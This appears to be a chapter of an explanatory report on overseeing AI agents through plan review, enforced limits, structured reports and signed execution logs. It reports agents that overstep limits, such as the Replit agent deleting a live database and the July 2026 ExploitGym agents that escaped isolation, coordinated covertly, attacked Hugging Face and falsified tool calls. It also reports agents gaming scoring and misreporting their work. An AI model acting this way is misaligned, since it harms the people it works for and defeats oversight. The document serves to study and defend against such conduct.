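Their own interviews with ten software practitioners suggest that many people read plans quickly. Six described skimming plans, limiting their reading time or approving plans with little scrutiny, and five had accepted plans they did not fully understand. Often they expected to inspect the result later or knew they could reverse the work. One spent less than five minutes on a plan but then read the resulting code line by line. Skimming the plan and checking the result closely is sensible when code is easy to change, but it wouldn't work for a plan that sends payments.

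A better plan format seems to change what reviewers ask for. Felder and colleagues had 16 developers each review one plan in Waypoint and another in the ordinary plan mode of Claude Code or Codex. The agents ran on Claude Sonnet 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. With Waypoint, the developers made 20 requests for tests or evidence, compared with 6 in the ordinary mode. They also made 15 corrections or additions to what the software should do, compared with 7, but fewer requests about how the plan was presented (7 compared with 12). Reviewing and revising took an average of 18.0 minutes with Waypoint and 8.2 minutes in the ordinary mode.

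The developers were also more willing to let the agent carry out a Waypoint plan without further changes, but they did no better on a comprehension quiz. The quiz had only three questions, mostly about an unfamiliar codebase, so it may have missed a real improvement. The researchers planted no errors in the plans, so their study shows that developers asked for more, but not whether they would have caught more bad plans.

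### When a flawed plan looks right

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this by giving 248 participants six everyday tasks with a simulated assistant. The assistant's plans for exchanging currency, paying a credit card bill and booking a television repair were known to be flawed, while its plans for setting an alarm, booking flights and organising a trip were correct.

The experiment had a two-by-two design, with 60 to 64 people in each of the four groups. Half of the participants could edit the plans, while the other half had to use them as written. Within each half, some could approve or correct each action during execution, and others had to accept whatever the agent did.

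The researchers measured three things. Calibrated trust is the share of cases in which a participant trusted a perfect plan or distrusted an imperfect one. Plan quality is the researchers' rating of the plan after any edits, from 1 to 5. Execution accuracy is the share of tasks that ended with the correct result.

| User involvement | Calibrated trust in the plan | Plan quality | Execution accuracy |
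|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.51 | 3.8 | 0.54 |
| Checking actions | 0.50 | 3.8 | 0.53 |
| Editing the plan | 0.50 | 3.6 | 0.47 |
| Both | 0.50 | 3.7 | 0.56 |

Half of the original plans were flawed, so a participant who trusted every plan would have scored 0.50. The participants did hardly any better. Their trust was calibrated in only 3–27% of cases on the three tasks with flawed plans, compared with 75–97% on the other tasks, depending on the task and group.

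Letting people edit the plans slightly lowered the plans' average quality, because people made some good plans worse. Editing did help with the currency task, in which the user wanted two transactions. The plan put both into one step, but the agent could turn each step into only one action, so it skipped a transaction. None of the people who had to use this plan as written got the correct result, compared with 10–13% of those who could edit it.

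Checking actions helped most with the trip task, where the plan was correct but the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Among participants who couldn't edit the plan, checking raised accuracy from 6% to 23%. Across all six tasks, neither editing the plan nor checking actions improved accuracy consistently.

He and colleagues suggest that the flawed plans misled people because they were clearly organised and covered most of what the user had asked for. One participant wrote, "The plans look nice, I do not find any space for improvement". The currency plan mentioned both transactions, so checking for them would not have revealed the flaw. Participants also had to work out what the software would do with each step, using a rule explained in the tutorial. The researchers propose showing the expected action beside each step, which would have made the missing transaction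 much easier to see.

The agent ran on GPT-3.5, a very old model, so its accuracy figures are a poor guide to current agents. The lasting finding is that people trusted a tidy plan whether or not it was right. Newer models should write fewer flawed plans, but those plans may look at least as convincing. Participants had less at stake than real users, since the money was simulated and a correct result earned them only five pence. Every flawed plan was also for a task that people in a pilot had rated as riskier, so the experiment can't separate the effect of risk from that of the flaws, though the risk should, if anything, have made participants more suspicious.

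### Whether agents follow their plans

In that experiment, the agent produced the wrong result about a third of the time even when the plan was perfect. Yet the developers interviewed by Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu trusted plans as a guide to an agent's work, and also judged the output by how good the plan seemed.

*From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) measured how closely coding agents follow a plan, using 21,120 attempts to fix software bugs. The study tested four models with eight plan settings. The standard plan had four phases: find the relevant code, reproduce the bug with a test, fix it, and validate the fix. The other settings removed the whole plan, removed or added a phase, changed the order of the phases, or reminded the agent of the plan every five steps.

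They scored each run on three measures:

- Phase coverage is the share of planned phases that the agent carried out at least once.
- Order is the share of planned phases that the agent first reached in the right relative order.
- Fidelity is the number of planned phases divided by the number of different phases that were either planned or carried out. It falls when the agent adds unplanned kinds of work.

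Overall compliance is the geometric mean of the three:

*compliance = (coverage × order × fidelity)^(1/3)*

In one run, the agent tried to reproduce the bug before looking through the code. It completed all four phases and added no others, but only three were in the right relative order:

(1 × 0.75 × 1)^(1/3) ≈ 0.91

The score weights every phase equally, which makes it a poor measure of safety. An agent that did the first three phases in order but never validated its fix would score 0.75 for coverage, 0.75 for order and 1 for fidelity. That averages to about 0.83, a high score for an agent that skipped the phase meant to catch its mistakes.

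All four models fixed more bugs with the plan than without it. Reminders raised success further, and they improved compliance for one model and left it about the same for the others. The developers in *The Work Behind Delegation* similarly kept the plan visible throughout the work instead of relying on the agent to remember it.

A poor plan could do more damage than no plan. Removing the reproduction or validation phase generally lowered success more than removing the whole plan. Part of this drop came from one model, DeepSeek-R1, which began producing tool calls that the harness couldn't read. Still, a reviewer who deletes a step to save time may do more harm than they expect.

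Some agents didn't follow instructions that conflicted with their usual way of working. The model Devstral-small, for example, often reproduced the bug before fixing it, even when told to fix it first. Compliance also fell by an average of 13% on a harder set of bugs. Liu and colleagues describe the plan as "only advisory", since nothing in the software forces the agent to follow it. They don't recommend strict compliance. Without a plan, some agents skipped the reproduction test, which they had been getting wrong, and fixed bugs they had failed to fix with the plan.

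In these tests, the plan was a standing instruction from developers. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) examined plans that agents wrote for themselves, using three models on web browsing, programming and simulated household tasks. When the agent received its own plan only as text, it completed the declared steps in order in 12–68% of runs, depending on the model and the set of tasks. Extra actions between the steps didn't count against it.

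The agents followed longer plans much less often. In the household tasks, they kept to 37–50% of plans with four or five steps, 5–21% of those with six or seven, and almost none of those with eight to ten. These figures are rough, because the software that checked compliance agreed only modestly with two human annotators (kappas of 0.31 and 0.34). The annotators agreed with each other about as little (0.35). Plans in ordinary language may often be too vague for anyone to tell whether an agent followed them.

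Oota and colleagues also built software that controlled how the agent carried out its plan. With one model, DeepSeek-V4, it raised success on the household tasks from 48% to 92% by carrying out several candidate plans and keeping the best result. That method is unsuitable when every attempt sends a real payment. When the software held the agent to a single fixed plan, the closest match to a plan that a person has approved, success was about 56%. Enforcing the plan did not lower this agent's success rate, but most of the improvement came from other methods.

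Plans that looked good did not reliably lead to success either. An AI judge's ratings of the household plans barely predicted which tasks the agents completed, with correlations of at most 0.18 in either direction. Most plans scored near the top of the scale, and this narrow range may have weakened the correlations. Still, the result gives reviewers another reason not to rely on how a plan reads.

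Agents did better in the Waypoint experiment, which used newer models. Once the developers had accepted the plans, the researchers had agents carry them out and checked whether the agents met the requirements that the developers had added. The agents met 31 of 33 in Waypoint plans and 11 of 18 in ordinary plans. Six of the seven unmet requirements in ordinary plans concerned tests, final checks or delivering the work in stages. The plan format may not explain the whole difference, because the Waypoint agents were also instructed to record evidence for each check as they worked.

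All 32 finished programs passed the researchers' tests, including one whose agent had stopped before making the planned changes to the web and mobile apps. Comparing that program with its plan revealed the omission. An approved plan is therefore still useful after the work is done, if someone compares it with the result.

In the earlier formula, an action that departs from the approved plan counts as one that never reached the gate, even if the reviewer read the plan carefully.

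### Approving limits that software checks

A reviewer can instead approve limits that software applies to every later action. Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, tried this in a self-driving laboratory, where automated equipment runs experiments and an agent helps direct them. Chemists had prepared 28 small samples to find which oxidant and dose produced the most of a particular dye. The agent chose which samples to measure next and interpreted the results.

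Before the campaign, a researcher approved its objective, the measure of success, the instrument method, the volume of each injection, the number of injections and the samples the agent could use. The researcher had to switch on the agent's access separately. The agent could then submit measurements without asking, but it had no direct route to the instrument. Software checked each submission against the approved limits and the state of the equipment. In the longest stretch without a message from the researcher, almost eight and a half hours, the agent submitted 13 samples and analysed 16 results.

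The software refused or deferred 12 of the agent's 465 tool calls. One was an attempt to use the instrument before the researcher had switched on access. Most of the others were duplicate requests or clashes over the instrument. None was an attempt to use an unapproved method or exceed the injection limit. The campaign shows that one approval can replace many routine ones, but it hardly tested how well the software would enforce the limits if an agent tried to break them. The researchers also didn't test the emergency stop, and the software didn't assess whether an experiment was chemically dangerous.

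The approval process did not cover later changes to the plan. About 20 minutes after approving the campaign, the researcher decided to have every sample measured and raised the limit from 20 injections to 30. The interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the new limit went into the campaign's record without passing through the approval step. The change was harmless and the researcher wanted it, but a limit that someone can change without review offers less protection than it seems to. Felder and colleagues recommend that approval screens require a new approval when a plan's scope, assumptions or evidence change.

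Limits can also affect how well an agent works. The researchers later repeated the search using stored measurements and different injection limits. With tight limits, the agent typically measured the best sample on about its seventh injection. When it had enough injections for all 28 samples, it tested them in sequence and reached the best one on its 21st. They ran this case only once, but it suggests a generous limit may lead an agent to search thoroughly instead of quickly.

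The laboratory's limits left the agent free to choose the order of its measurements and which to repeat. That is an advantage over enforcing a fixed list of steps, since coding agents sometimes did better by departing from their plan. For the receipts, the employee could let the agent organise the work while the harness restricted it to the Lisbon folder, new claims for this trip and a maximum total. The agent would need fresh approval to open last year's claims. The employee would still have to check the plan's assumptions, because a refund entered as an expense could stay within all three limits.

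## How the agent's report should be structured

A reviewer usually learns what an agent did from the agent's own report, but each claim in the report still needs evidence. If an agent writes "I submitted all 30 receipts and the total matches", it makes two claims. The evidence for them is in the expense system, whose entries would be different if the claims were false. The agent could write the same sentence even then, because the model composes the report and the harness usually doesn't check it against the actions the harness carried out.

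### The Replit database

In July 2025, the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing Replit's coding agent. The agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies during a freeze meant to prevent any changes (Fortune, 2025). It then told Lemkin that a rollback, which returns a project to an earlier state, would not restore the data.

The agent was wrong about whether the database could be recovered. In posts that the news site LatestLY reproduced, Lemkin wrote that the agent had called a rollback impossible and said it had destroyed every version of the database, but that the rollback worked. The Stack, a technology publication, pointed out that Replit's documentation described rollbacks as covering database changes.

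Replit's chief executive confirmed the deletion, but the account of the agent's false statement comes from Lemkin. Unusually, the agent made things sound worse than they were, and a user who believed it might have given up on recoverable data. Nobody had checked the agent's claim that it had "panicked" either, though many readers took it as a confession. Lemkin told Fortune that he would now challenge such a statement instead of relying on it.

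### How often agents overstate what they have done

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) compared 435 agent reports from real programming sessions with the records of the work. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 reports (37%), and 100 of those reports contained more than one. The sessions came from developers who had agreed to publish their logs, so the rate may differ elsewhere.

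The researchers also classified 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. In about 69% of them, the agent had overstated what its work achieved, though it had often done some real work. One agent merged changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the code and reported "Done", but it had sent the code to the wrong repository. Another reported that a new fix was "deployed and healthy", although the health check had tested the previous version. Dealing with a disputed claim took an average of four further messages from the user and almost 13 minutes of recorded agent time.

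*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) measured a simpler kind of overstatement. The researchers planted defects in sets of files and asked agents based on 12 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, to review the files, for example to look for security flaws in a billing service. They counted a file as read if the agent saw even one line that appeared nowhere else.

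| What the agent did and reported | Reviews | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Read something from every file | 366 | 32% |
| Left files unread and admitted it | 152 | 77% |
| Left files unread and didn't mention it | 213 | 42% |
| Left files unread but claimed a complete review | 409 | 58% |

In a study by Smyth and colleagues, agents left at least one file unread in 68% of the reviews, and 80% of the reports on those incomplete reviews were misleading. In more than a quarter of the incomplete reviews, the agent didn't claim the review was complete but didn't mention the gap either. A reviewer who checks every sentence of such a report will find nothing wrong, so a good report needs a place to state what the agent did not do. The agents that admitted a gap missed the most defects, but the reader knew to look further. The study used only five scenarios, all designed to demand thoroughness,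 so these rates don't describe agents' work in general.

False reports of success also occur in customer service. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 1,730 failed attempts at simulated tasks. Agents claimed success in 45% of airline failures and 47% of shop failures, but in only 3% of telecoms failures, where the simulated customer could check the result independently. This suggests that independent checks discourage false claims, although only the telecoms setting had them and it may have differed in other ways.

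Claims of completion seem to deserve more suspicion than admissions of failure. In *AgentSWE* (2026), a test in which agents built or improved other agents, the records contradicted nine final reports, all of which had claimed completion. They contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure. A report of failure can also be wrong, as the Replit agent's claim about the rollback was.

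Some agents may report success because they were misled. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) describes an agent that submitted a return to an online shop, received a forged confirmation and declared the task finished without checking the order's status. Test results can also mislead. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) found no association between passing the final test and silently missing fewer requirements.

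Training may encourage agents to overstate what they have done. Smyth and colleagues suggest that if graders reward reports that look successful, an agent that admits a gap may score worse than one that hides it. Alternatively, the training tasks may have been so easy that agents always did what they reported, and so never learned the difference between finishing a task and claiming to have finished it. The researchers tested neither explanation.

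### Three studies of people checking an agent's work

Reviewers could in principle catch these errors by reading the agent's trace. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how well this works, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. All three used Magentic-UI, the Microsoft prototype described earlier.

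In the opening study, participants ran three tasks at once: ordering a pizza, collecting every tuna appetiser from a recipe site, and calculating how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. The trace described each action and included summaries and screenshots. Participants found it long and repetitive, and missed small errors that changed the result. Among finished attempts, one of nine pizza orders, five of ten recipe lists and ten of twelve aquarium calculations were wrong.

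The family in the aquarium task had two adults and children aged five and two, and planned four visits. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them reached the correct answer. Ticket prices also varied by day, and the three participants who noticed this wanted different calculations, based on average, highest or weekend prices. Only two noticed that the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington State, whose residents can ask for a different price. Participants therefore had difficulty judging the total without knowing which choices the agent had made.

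The next study replaced the long trace with three shorter displays, though participants could still open it in full. A flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. A text with citations explained the answer and linked its statements to screenshots. The third display listed the task's requirements, each marked as completed or not, and the agent's assumptions. With each display, participants judged three finished answers, two of which were wrong.

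| Display | Wrong answers recognised | Right answers accepted | Average time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 min |
| Text with citations | 52% | 83% | 6.5 min |
| Requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 8.7 min |

The list of requirements and assumptions did best but took longest. The evidence for its advantage is weak, because the percentages for wrong answers correspond to 9, 12 and 15 of 23 judgements. Each display also came with different questions, so the flowchart's questions may have been harder.

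For the final study, the researchers combined the useful parts in one interface and compared it with the ordinary trace. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if this was unknown, or a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. Requirements and assumptions linked to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants used each interface to judge two right answers and two wrong ones.

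| Measure | Ordinary trace | Combined interface | Effect size (*g*) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time taken when participants found an error | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Confidence when participants missed an error (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

Hedges' *g* expresses a difference between two averages in units of the typical spread of the results:

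*g ≈ (average with the new interface − average with the old one) / typical spread*

For time, the spread was about 62 seconds, so the effect size is (230 − 271) / 62 ≈ −0.66, or −0.65 after a correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, so participants who found an error found it moderately faster, by about 41 seconds. Accuracy barely changed. When participants missed an error, they were much more confident in their wrong judgement, by more than a point on a seven-point scale.

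With only 12 people, all three estimates are very uncertain. The intervals for time and accuracy include zero, and the one for confidence barely excludes it. Across all judgements, including those where participants found no error, the new interface saved only about 12 seconds.

The published averages also imply that the better display didn't help participants catch more wrong answers, since they missed 11 of the 24 with each interface. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from participants accepting more of the right answers, two of which they had rejected with the ordinary trace.

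### Why a sensible process is so convincing

Participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. One wrote that the steps "seem logical, so I would believe it is correct". But wrong answers often come from a reasonable process. The right way to calculate the saving is to look up the pass and ticket prices, multiply by four and subtract, so a flowchart of these steps would look the same whether the agent found the youth price or guessed it.

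A sensible-looking process is weak evidence that an answer is right. Suppose, for example, that 80 of 100 answers are right, and the process looks sensible for 95% of the right answers and 90% of the wrong ones. Then 76 right answers and 18 wrong ones have a sensible-looking process, so a reviewer who sees one should raise their estimate that the answer is right only from 80% to 81% (76 / 94). A screenshot of the youth price is much better evidence, because an agent that guessed the price wouldn't have one.

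Participants also tended to check the easy parts, such as the arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere. Evidence could reassure them without showing whether the agent's work was correct. Mitchell and colleagues similarly cite research in which people took fluent writing or the mere presence of citations as a sign of accuracy.

AI reviewers have a similar weakness. Advani found that AI judges were more likely to believe an agent had finished if it ended with confident language. Given one false success and one real one, even the best judge would identify the false one only about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

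Reviewers should still be able to see the agent's process, because participants also used it to find errors. Some felt lost with only the list of requirements and assumptions, and they went back to the full trace more often than with the other displays. A report should therefore start with the result and let the reviewer open the relevant step.

### A report format

These failures suggest five parts for a report:

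- The requirements, taken from the success criteria, each with a status of met, not met or unknown. This prevents a general "Done" from covering a missing part.
- The assumptions that affect the result, so that the reviewer can change them.
- What the agent looked for and didn't find, so that a guess can't silently fill the gap.
- Departures from the approved plan, including steps the agent skipped.
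- A link from each claim to the record behind it.

The link should lead to something that would look different if the claim were false. In the pizza task, one participant read in the trace that the agent had added three items to the cart and believed it, although the cart contained only two. A link to the cart itself, rather than to the agent's description of it, would have revealed the error. Yang and colleagues add that each claim should come with the version it concerns, the conditions of the check and whatever remains unverified. The agent that reported a healthy deployment would then have had to name the version that passed.

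Here is the format filled in for the aquarium task, with invented prices and step numbers. Suppose the passes cost $250, an adult day ticket costs $40 and the two-year-old enters free. The agent can't find the price for the five-year-old, *p*. The saving over four visits is:

*4 × (2 × 40 + p) − 250 = 70 + 4p*

| Part | Entry | Status | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | The passes save $70 plus four times the youth ticket price | Incomplete | Calculation, step 14 |
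| Requirement | Annual passes for the family: $250 | Met | Pass page, step 4 |
| Requirement | Adult day tickets: $40 each | Met for one date | Ticket page, step 7 |
| Requirement | Day ticket for the two-year-old: free | Met | Ticket page, step 7 |
| Requirement | Day ticket for the five-year-old | Unknown | Searches, steps 8–11 |
| Assumption | All four visits have the prices of the date checked | User to confirm | Selected date, step 7 |
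| Assumption | The family lives outside Washington State | User to confirm | Empty residency box, step 6 |
| Sought and not found | Youth price, on the aquarium's site and a travel site | Still missing | Pages opened, steps 8–11 |
| Departure from plan | Opened a travel site, although the plan allowed only the aquarium's own | No figure used | Page opened, step 11 |

An agent that guessed a youth price of $30 would report a saving of $190. If the real price were $20, the saving would be $150, and the family could not detect the error from the single figure. The incomplete answer is more useful because the family can look up one price and finish the calculation.

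There is some evidence that a fixed format makes agents more honest. In *Failure-Transparent Agents*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave six models 100 tasks in which a necessary tool had failed, for example because a file was missing. With ordinary instructions, the models falsely reported success in 22.8% of responses. An instruction to be open about failures reduced the rate to 9.3%. Requiring separate fields for status, evidence, limitations and next action reduced it to 0.8%, and the share of useful responses rose from 74.9% to 98.8%.

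Every task in the experiment involved a failure, which suits the format. The results therefore can't show whether the same fields would make an agent report problems when everything had worked. For the three models tested first, most of the false reports came from prompts that demanded a definite answer or asked the model to hide the failure. The required fields also came with new wording, so the layout alone may not explain the improvement.

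The harness should fill in what it can from its own records, such as which files the agent opened. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026) concludes that an agent's own status reports help with diagnosis but are unsafe as the only authority. In one of its tests, software stopped the agent whenever a required status marker was missing, which ended 22.7% of the runs before the agent had completed the work. The report should therefore mark an empty field as missing, and the task should continue.

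### Whether a tidy report creates false confidence

A report like this could make the problem worse, because a table full of "met" looks thorough. The combined interface made people more confident in the wrong answers they accepted, and Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green ticks contributed. One participant said a tick made the system seem "100% confident". Another accepted the results because the steps, requirements and assumptions all made sense.

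In that study, the researchers prepared the display by hand from the agent's account, so a requirement the agent wrongly claimed to have met got a green tick, as if someone had checked it. It would be safer to mark a requirement "met" only when a record from outside the agent's own account supports the claim, and "reported by the agent" otherwise. Nobody has yet tested whether this distinction would prevent the false confidence.

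The order of the entries could also help. One participant suggested highlighting unverified requirements and listing assumptions by importance. In the aquarium example, the missing youth price would then come first. The reviewer could also open the record behind at least one claim that would change the decision, even when every status is "met".

Software can check claims before the report reaches the reviewer. Yang and colleagues built a detector that compares each claim with the agent's records. It found 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of its alarms were correct. A report without alarms may therefore still be wrong. Labelling it "verified" would encourage the same overconfidence as a green tick. The researchers warn that training agents to satisfy an imperfect detector may teach them to evade it.

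Even with these precautions, the objection is still a serious one. Fixed fields seem to improve what agents disclose, at least when a tool has failed, but no study described here shows that better reports help people catch more errors. The test proposed earlier for approval screens, which uses deliberately wrong summaries, would also work for reports. It should include overcautious reports too, because an agent could avoid every false claim by marking everything "unknown", leaving the reviewer to do the whole check alone.

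## Full logs of what the agent did

Linking each claim in a report to a record helps only if the record is reliable. The harness can provide a reliable record by keeping an execution log while the agent works. The log also covers what the agent left out of its report.

### What a full log contains

A full log lets someone who wasn't present reconstruct the work without relying on the agent's account. It needs at least these fields.

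| Field | What the harness records | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | The user's messages and any standing rules or policies given to the agent | What the user asked for and allowed |
| Model and harness | The name and exact version of each | Which other work a faulty version may have affected |
| Tool calls | Each tool and its exact arguments | What the agent tried to do |
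| Results | What each tool returned, including errors | What information the agent had |
| Times | When each event happened | The order of events and the time spent on reviews |
| Files changed | A fingerprint of each file before and after | Which step changed a file |
| Approvals | The request as displayed, the answer and who gave it | Who allowed the action, and what they saw |

Kainan and Hershman (2026), in *Agentic process evidence*, propose a log format that can hold most of this, and it distinguishes the model a user requested from the one that ran. But the format requires only a session identifier, the name and version of the harness, and at least one event with its own identifier, type and time. A log can therefore follow the format and still leave most questions unanswered. The format also doesn't require a record of each approval, although the paper cites a security standard that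 asks for the approver's identity, the time, the details of the action and the decision.

Here is part of an invented log for the Lisbon receipts, in which the agent enters the hotel's €60 refund as an expense.

| Time | Event | Details |
|---|---|---|
| 09:02:10 | Session starts | User: Ana Reis; model and harness versions |
| 09:02:11 | Instruction | "Claim my Lisbon receipts. Leave earlier claims alone." |
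| 09:04:31 | Tool call and result | Read slip 18; text returned: "Hotel, refund, €60.00" |
| 09:05:12 | Tool call, blocked | Edit a claim from last year; outside the permitted scope |
| 09:06:02 | Approval request | Submit expense: €60.00, category hotel |
| 09:06:04 | Approval | Approved by Ana Reis |
| 09:06:05 | Result | Claim created, payment started |
| 09:06:40 | Agent's report | "All 30 receipts submitted. The total matches." |

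The agent's report is accurate but incomplete, and the expense system shows an ordinary €60 hotel claim. Only the log shows that the tool read the slip correctly and returned the word "refund", so the company needs to change how the agent handles refunds, and a better scanner wouldn't help. The log also shows that Reis approved the claim two seconds after the request appeared, and that the request didn't mention a refund.

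The blocked attempt to edit last year's claim did not show in the result. Reviewers of a coding agent's work often look at a diff, which lists the lines that differ between the old and new files. A diff also omits anything the agent tried and failed to do, or did and later undid.

### Four properties of a reliable log

A log can contain all these fields and still be misleading. Its reliability depends on whether it is complete, whether the agent can influence it, whether someone could alter it unnoticed, and whether it is linked to the outcome. A log may have any of these properties without the others.

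A log is complete if it contains every relevant event. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 90 studies and found that existing methods usually record an agent's own model and tool calls well, but less consistently record exchanges between agents or the permissions behind an action. Companies need these records to find out who allowed an action. A long log can still be incomplete, since thousands of file operations won't show who approved a payment. Later analysis can't recover unrecorded events, and these gaps also weaken automatic monitors, as the invoice monitor tests showed.

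Where a log is recorded affects what it misses. Software built into the harness can link each call to the user's request, but it may not detect a program that the agent starts outside the harness. Software at the network boundary can record that program's connections, but it may be unable to link them to the request that led to them. According to the survey, few systems combine the two.

Independence means the agent cannot write to the log or control what goes into it. If the Lisbon agent could edit its own log, it could delete the record of the blocked attempt. Kainan and Hershman therefore recommend that the agent's tools have no access to the stored logs or the key used to sign them.

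An agent or an employee could edit a log after it is recorded. Someone who has kept the log's original hash can detect such an edit. A hash is a short fingerprint that software calculates from a file, and changing even one character produces a different hash.

Linking each log to its outcome lets someone trace a wrong claim or a broken program back to the sessions that produced it. Without that link, a company may have thousands of accurate logs and still not know which ones to read to understand a particular payment.

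### Signing a log and linking it to a commit

Kainan and Hershman's design, published in October 2026, mainly addresses the last two properties. In software development, the outcome is usually a commit, a saved set of code changes with its own identifier. The design works in four steps:

1. Software attached to the harness records each session, including the instructions, tool calls, results and replies.
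2. When someone makes a commit, the software uploads the logs and writes a statement that names the commit and lists each log with its hash. The statement also names the harness, the responsible person and any reviewers.
3. The software signs the statement with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the secret key signed exactly this text.
4. Before the code goes into use, a separate gate checks the signature, confirms that the statement is about this commit, and fetches the logs. It then applies the company's rules, such as requiring a named reviewer.

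For each log, the gate recalculates the hash and checks that:

*hash of the stored log = hash in the signed statement*

If the two differ, someone has changed the log since the signing, and the gate blocks the code. It also blocks a commit that has no statement. The signature can't stop someone from deleting a log, but the gate would detect that a listed log was missing. The gate has to report missing evidence as a failure rather than skip the check, because the code-hosting service GitHub, for example, counts a skipped check as passed.

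A valid signature doesn't show that the record is complete or accurate. If a developer used a second agent session that the recording software didn't capture, the statement would list only the first session and its signature would still be valid. The signature would also be valid if the software recorded the wrong command. Kainan and Hershman acknowledge both limits and say that the recording software has to be trustworthy.

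In their example log, the agent reports that it has added code to a new file, but the hash recorded after the write is the hash of an empty file. This is presumably a placeholder in an invented example. Still, if someone signed that log, its signature and hashes would pass every check, even though the record contradicts the agent's report.

The paper describes the design but doesn't report any use of it, so there is no evidence yet of how many sessions it would miss or how often it would block good work. Kainan and Hershman work for JFrog, which sells software for storing code packages, and their examples store the logs on JFrog's service. The technical argument relies on established signing methods, so this connection doesn't undermine it, but an independent test would be useful.

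### Checking the work and finding the cause of a failure

Logs let people check whether an agent met requirements for how it worked, as well as for what it produced. The survey by Wang and colleagues describes AudAgent, which turns a written privacy policy into precise rules and checks whether an agent's use of data follows them. Another tool, ProvenanceGuard, splits an agent's answer into factual claims and checks whether the tools' output supports each one. In the receipts example, software could search the log for any attempt to change an earlier claim. It would report the blocked attempt, but it would not flag the refund unless someone had written a rule about refunds.

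Finding the cause of a failure is harder, because the failure may appear long after the mistake. Reis might notice only that the total is €120 too high, but the decisive error came earlier, when the agent treated the refund slip as an expense. When several agents work together, the agent that submits the wrong claim may only have relied on another agent's mistake.

Some methods compare many runs of the same task and look for steps that are common in failures and rare in successes. Such a pattern suggests a cause but doesn't establish it. A method called DoVer tests the suspected cause by changing the message or plan in question and rerunning the rest of the task. In the Lisbon case, an investigator could mark the slip as a deduction and see whether the total came out right. They would need a copy of the expense system, since rerunning the task on the real one would start new payments.

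Logs are often too long for people to read, so investigators increasingly have AI search them. One danger is that the software, which first cuts a long log down to what looks relevant, may discard the decisive step. No later analysis of the shortened log can then find it.

The AI also makes mistakes on the material it does examine. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 logs contain a serious breach, and that an AI search finds 87% of them but also flags 5% of the harmless logs. The 87% is the share of unfaithful claims that the detector by Yang, He and colleagues found. A person would then have to read about 59 logs, only 9 of them with a breach, and would probably never see the tenth breach. That is far less work than reading all 1,000 logs, but it doesn't guarantee that the other 941 are harmless.

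### Reconstructing the July 2026 incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was using a set of tasks called ExploitGym to test how well its models could exploit software flaws. Agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated left the test environment and, between July 11 and 13, broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They reconstructed the agents' behaviour mainly from about 1,300 transcripts, each with one agent's actions and written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged.

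They established that roughly 1,200 agents had communicated on a message board that OpenAI had not authorised, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as instructed, and they looked for ways to make the automatic scoring accept a false solution. The attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the scoring worked, and none of this could have been learned from the test scores alone.

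The researchers also used the two kinds of record to estimate how complete their evidence was. They picked 100 random messages from the board and searched the transcripts for the action that had produced each one. They concluded that the transcripts contained a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. A company could run the same test by picking random payments from its bank records and checking whether each appears in an agent's log.

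The choice of transcripts mattered too. OpenAI first provided about 285, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. It later added an overlapping set of 1,196 from agents that had used the message board, and the researchers substantially revised their report. From the first set, they could see how some agents took part, but they could not reliably judge how many did or what the others were doing.

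The transcripts had three main defects:

- About 7% contained at least one falsified tool call, so the recorded action or its result was not the real one. All the cases that the researchers found were small, obvious tests. They found no sign of more extensive falsification but could not rule it out.
- Most lacked small parts of the agent's activity, and an unknown share ended too early.
- They gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. The researchers had to estimate these, and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved.

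The falsified calls show that the record wasn't independent of the agents, which had influenced what went into it. Signing the transcripts afterwards wouldn't have helped, because valid signatures would have protected the false entries along with the rest.

### When AI reads the logs

Many of the transcripts ran to several million tokens, the words and parts of words that a model processes. A million tokens is roughly 750,000 words, which takes about 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Even at a million tokens each, all 1,300 transcripts would have taken one person more than 30 years of full-time work to read.

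The researchers therefore had agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, using about $400,000 in computing credits from OpenAI. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was itself hard to check. One agent overlooked a large amount of data when preparing a chart. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts.

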